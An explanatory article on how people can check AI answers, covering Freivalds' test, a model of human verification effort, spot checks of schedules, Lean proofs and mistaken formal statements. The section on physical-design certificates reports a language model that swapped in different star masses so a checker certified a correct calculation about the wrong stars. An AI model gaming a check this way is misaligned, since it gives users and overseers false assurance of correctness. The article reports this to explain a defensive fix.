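| Neither | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Pass |
| First | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Pass |
| Second | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Fail |
| Both | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Fail |

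The wrong product passes half the time. A wrong product of larger matrices can't pass more often, because including or leaving out a column with an error changes the difference between the two totals, so the totals can't match in both cases. A wrong product therefore passes five rounds, each with new coin tosses, at most 1 time in 32. The user has to toss the coins after the chatbot gives its product, because otherwise the chatbot could put the error in a column that the test leaves out.

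The test saves more work on larger matrices. For two 20 × 20 matrices, repeating the multiplication takes 15,600 additions and multiplications, and five rounds of the test take 11,700. For two 1,000 × 1,000 matrices, repeating the multiplication takes about 2 billion, and five rounds of the test take about 30 million.

### How many checks are enough

Freivalds' test is one example in the model that Zhang and colleagues propose for a person who questions an AI system. The person's evidence is a number that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄, where

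q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q)

Here q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c is the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. The person accepts the claim once the evidence reaches 1/δ, where δ is the largest acceptable chance of accepting a false claim. The person rejects the claim if any check fails, or if they run out of time or energy before the evidence reaches 1/δ.

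Suppose δ is 5%, so the threshold is 20. If the person never makes a mistake, each pass of Freivalds' test doubles the evidence, which reaches 32 after five passes. If the person might make a mistake in one check out of ten, q̄ is 0.55 instead of 0.5. Five passes then give only 19.9, so the person needs a sixth pass.

Zhang and colleagues prove soundness, meaning that a false claim reaches the threshold with probability at most δ, even if the AI system adapts its replies to earlier questions. The guarantee that true claims are accepted, called completeness, is weaker because a true claim can fail in any round. The chance of accepting a true claim is at least the product, over all rounds, of the chance that the system answers adequately and the chance that the person performs the check correctly. If the system always answers adequately and the person performs each of six checks correctly 90%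 of the time, that minimum is only 53%.

More checks therefore let fewer false claims through but reject more true ones. Tiredness makes this worse, and a person with a fixed amount of effort can give less of it to each check as checks are added. In one example, the person performs the first check correctly 98.5% of the time and each later one slightly less often. Using 2 to 11 checks keeps false acceptances below 10% and false rejections below 20%. With a twelfth check, false rejections could exceed 20%.

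The model can also show when several small checks are better than one big one. Here the limits are 5% for false acceptances and 10% for false rejections:

| How the person checks a 20 × 20 product | Wrong products accepted, at most | Right products accepted, at least |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplies the matrices again | 6.2% | 93.8% |
| Runs Freivalds' test five times | 3.3% | 91.1% |

Only the five small checks meet both limits, but this result depends on Zhang and colleagues' illustrative assumptions about how hard each kind of check is for a person. If the full multiplication were half as hard as they assumed, it would meet both limits too.

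Their simulations used no human participants, so they do not supply the missing measurements. One language model gave answers, and a second, usually weaker one questioned it. On a set of 198 difficult science questions, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 7 of 47 wrong answers and 101 of 151 right ones without a change. On 513 harder questions, it accepted 32% of the wrong answers and 25% of the right ones, so its approval was no sign that an answer was right. Haiku chose its own questions and had no evidence threshold, so these results don't test the guarantees either. They show that a long exchange of questions and answers is not enough to verify an answer if the questions have no known chance of exposing an error.

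### Spot checks of a conference schedule

Random checks of a conference schedule have a known chance of exposing an error. The organiser in the earlier example draws each check at random from a complete list of requirements, one of which is that a speaker called Lee can't have two sessions at once. If the organiser draws that requirement and finds that Lee has a keynote from 10:00 to 10:30 and a panel from 10:15 to 10:45, they reject the schedule.

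Now suppose the list has 20 requirements and the schedule violates only one. Each draw has a 95% chance of missing the clash. If the organiser puts each requirement back before drawing again, it takes 59 draws to bring the chance of missing the clash every time below 5% (0.95⁵⁸ is about 5.1% and 0.95⁵⁹ is about 4.8%). Checking all 20 requirements once takes about a third of the work and will find the clash if the organiser makes no mistakes.

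| Requirements violated, out of 20 | Draws for a miss chance below 5%, with repeats | Draws without repeats |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 20 |
| 2 | 29 | 16 |
| 5 | 11 | 9 |
| 10 | 5 | 4 |

If there are five violations, 11 draws are enough. But the organiser doesn't know how many there are, so 11 passed checks can rule out a very bad schedule but not one with a single clash. A single clash is even harder to rule out when the list is longer. Even a schedule with ten sessions can have 100 requirements, one for each session and two for each of the 45 pairs. Zhang and colleagues calculate that an organiser who performs 90% of checks correctly needs 332 passed checks to accept the schedule at the 5% level.

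Sampling takes little effort only when an error shows up in many places. Freivalds' test works because it combines many numbers in each round, so at least half of the possible tests will detect a single wrong number. A clash between two sessions, however, shows up only when the organiser looks at that pair.

### A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Spot checks are also a poor way to check a mathematical proof, because one false step can ruin it. A formal proof spells out every step so that a computer can check each one against the basic rules of logic. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how AI changed the writing of formal proofs. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took people about 20 work-years. In 2026 Anthropic's AI wrote a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's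 Last Theorem in 11 days, using Lean, the proof-checking language most popular with mathematicians.

The Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge published a proof of the Riemann hypothesis on 20 November 2026, which he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers. Claimed proofs of it usually come as papers and turn out to be wrong. Maier (2026) notes in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this one came only as Lean code, without a paper.

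A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified that the proof was correct. Mathlib is Lean's main library of definitions and theorems. Nobody had read all 17 million lines, but dozens of people had compiled the code, and several independently written programs had checked every step. Two of these programs have been formally proved never to accept a false proof, as long as set theory is consistent. This protection is useful because Lean had a flaw earlier in the year that could make it accept a false proof.

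In *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Sutherland (2026) reports that the fastest program took 3 minutes and 15 seconds to check the proof on a computer running 64 threads, and that another took almost 28 minutes with 80 threads. Even the fastest check needs about 50 GB of memory, more than most laptops have.

Most people will therefore rely on someone else's report that the check succeeded. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), the mathematician Benjamin Friedman writes that he believes claims verified in Lean but considers this basically an appeal to authority. This fairly describes an ordinary reader's position, but relying on such a report is still safer than relying on one expert, because anyone with a large enough computer can repeat the check and expose a false report.

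### Whether the formal statement is the right one

Lean can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but a person has to check that the statement matches what mathematicians meant. For the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Artificial Wasteland's *The Twenty Lines* counts about 20 lines to read, including four related theorems. The hypothesis itself takes one line. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a number s, and s is neither a negative even number nor 1, then the real part of s is ½.

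That line would be false without its exception for negative even numbers, since the zeta function is zero at −2. It also excludes 1 because the zeta function has no value there, but every function in Lean must have a value everywhere. Mathlib's definition happens to give about −0.977 at 1. If it gave 0 instead, the line would also be false without the exception for 1, which an early formal version left out.

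Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how easily a statement can go wrong. Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when n is at least 3 and a, b and c are positive whole numbers. If someone types "natural numbers" instead, Lean accepts the statement as properly written, but it is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

A formal statement that is true but weaker than intended is more dangerous than a false one, because it can have a valid proof. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. According to Xena, of the 290 theorems with Lean code, about 38 have code that doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper announces a proof of Lech's conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed that the code stated the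 main results, but a reader who saw only that a paper came with checked code could easily assume it did.

Twenty lines is also unusually little to read. For a recent AI proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a famously long theorem, the definitions behind the statement fill about 5,600 lines. The Xena post reports that its author had not met anyone who had carefully checked the most intricate definitions.

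A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof that accompanies it. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a test in which a chatbot was given a wrong proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The written proof used the factors (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the chatbot's Lean version used the correct ones, (x − 1)²(x + 1). Lean's acceptance of that version shows that the claim is true, but not that the written proof is right. A reader could have caught the error by setting x to 0, where the expression equals 1 but the wrong factors give −1.

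Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. They argue that the Lean code doesn't show that the written proof is correct, not that the written proof is wrong. This matters to a student who wants to learn from the written argument, but not to someone who just wants to know whether the theorem is true.

### Turning a user's own rules into checkable ones

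Everyday users have the same problem when software translates their wishes into formal rules. Lee, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *U-Define*, describe a planning tool that does this. Suppose a parent is planning a family trip and types the rule that children must put on flotation devices before swimming. The tool works in four steps:

1. A language model translates the rule into temporal logic, a formal language for the order of events.
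2. The tool translates the result back into ordinary English, and the parent approves it or deletes it and tries again.
3. A second model writes three plans and converts them into a form that a checking program can read.
4. The program compares each plan with the rules and lists any violations.

The parent can also mark a wish, such as a relaxed pace, as a preference. A language model then rates how well the plan fits that preference, with no formal check.

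Lee and colleagues compared 36 translated rules with versions they had written themselves and found an average similarity of 83.12%. For three converted plans, the similarity was 97.4%. These figures measure how closely the text matched, not how many translations were correct. Many differences affected only the wording, but some changed the meaning. For example, one rule said the cook must get a snack during the cooking, but the translation only required a snack at some point, so a plan with a snack after dinner would pass.

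A user could catch this at the second step by noticing that "during the cooking" is missing from the English version. Park's study of planted errors found that people often miss such omissions. Lee and colleagues measured how satisfied users were and how often they revised their rules, but not how many wrong translations they caught.

Twelve everyday users tried the tool with and without its formal rules and preferences. They found the full version more useful than a plain language model and needed fewer rounds of corrections. But each formal check took about three minutes, and half the users were frustrated when the tool misread a rule or missed a violation, with one calling a repeated miss "a deal breaker". Users expect more of a strict rule than of a preference, so an unreliable formal check may disappoint them more than a rating presented as approximate.

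Six professionals, including an accountant and a construction manager, had more trouble. Temporal logic could express "paint the walls before installing the toilet", but it could not express "stay within a $3500 budget", "at least one faculty speaker" or a permit that takes a month. A spreadsheet could easily check the budget. The tool would be more useful if it sent each rule to a suitable checker and told users which rules it couldn't check.

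### Certificates for physical designs

An AI system can also get a certificate by changing the question. In *Structural Certification for Reliable Physical Design with Language Models* (June 2026), Vyas and Stoev paired Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older Google model, with ordinary programs that calculate whether a design obeys the relevant physical equations. The designs included drone rotors, electrical filters and drug particles. If a design failed, the program reported by how much, and the model tried again.

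The model produced certified designs for 44 of 50 achievable goals with the programs, while only 26 of its 50 designs were valid without them. Of the six failures with the programs, two were technical timeouts, three occurred because the model stopped without a verdict, and one occurred because it wrongly declared the goal impossible. The system declares a goal impossible after several different attempts fail for the same reason, which is much weaker evidence than a certificate.

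Vyas and Stoev also set impossible goals. For example, the model had to confirm that a pair of stars with masses of 36 and 29 suns has a "chirp mass", a quantity calculated from the two masses, of 50 suns, when the correct value is 28.1. In one version of the system, the model passed both the masses and the claimed result to the checking program. It sometimes substituted other masses that do give 50, so the program certified a correct calculation about the wrong stars. The model obtained false certificates in 19 of 45 such trials.

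The remedy was to have the program take the masses from the user's request and calculate the result itself, so the model could change only what the user had left open. This version gave no false certificates in 80 trials across two models. The design matters more than the number of trials, because the model cannot submit a different pair of masses. Programs that match figures to sources have a similar weakness if the model can choose which table row to cite. The same remedy would help where the question determines the row.

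A certificate of this kind covers only the equations, so a drug particle can satisfy the equations for stability and still clump in the laboratory because of forces they leave out. The simplest designs did not need a language model. A short program with no AI solved all 14 of the filter and chirp-mass problems that Vyas and Stoev gave it, though someone had to enter the numbers in the right form.

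### Which everyday questions allow such tests

Few everyday questions need Lean, but quite a few have answers that a person can test in a minute.

| Question | What the answer can include | What the test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Which of these receipts add up to €212.40? | The receipts, to add up | Whether another set gives the same total |
| Is there a train that arrives before nine? | One train to look up in the official timetable | Delays and cancellations |
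| Do any of these appointments clash? | Two that overlap, or the whole list in order of time | Travel time and anything else not on the list |
| What is the cheapest flight? | One flight and its price | Whether a cheaper one exists |
| Does this spreadsheet formula always work? | A few examples with known results | Every other input |
| How much paracetamol may I take? | The number of tablets, worked out from the daily maximum | The maximum itself and the exceptions |
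| Should I accept this job? | Sums about pay and travel | Most of what matters |

An answer is easiest to check when a single example proves it. One train that arrives before nine proves that such a train exists, just as one pair of factors greater than one proves that a number isn't prime. If the chatbot replies that there is no such train, the traveller has to go through the whole timetable. The claim that a flight is the cheapest is hard to check for the same reason, since it means that no cheaper flight exists. A good layout can make this kind of claim easier to check. For example, if appointments are listed by start time, the reader can confirm that none overlap by comparing each one with the next.

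No calculation can supply the safe dose of a medicine, because the evidence comes from patients and trials. Zhang and colleagues say their guarantees also do not cover creative work, personal preferences or contested judgements, which have no agreed right answer. They also exclude claims about how a program behaves on every input. A Lean proof can sometimes settle such a claim, but somebody still has to state correctly what the program is supposed to do.

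Users can sometimes get a testable answer by asking a narrower question. Someone choosing a phone contract could ask for the total cost of three specific contracts over two years, with the monthly price, the fees and the calculation for each. They can check the prices on the companies' websites and the calculations with a calculator. They still won't know whether a fourth company is cheaper.
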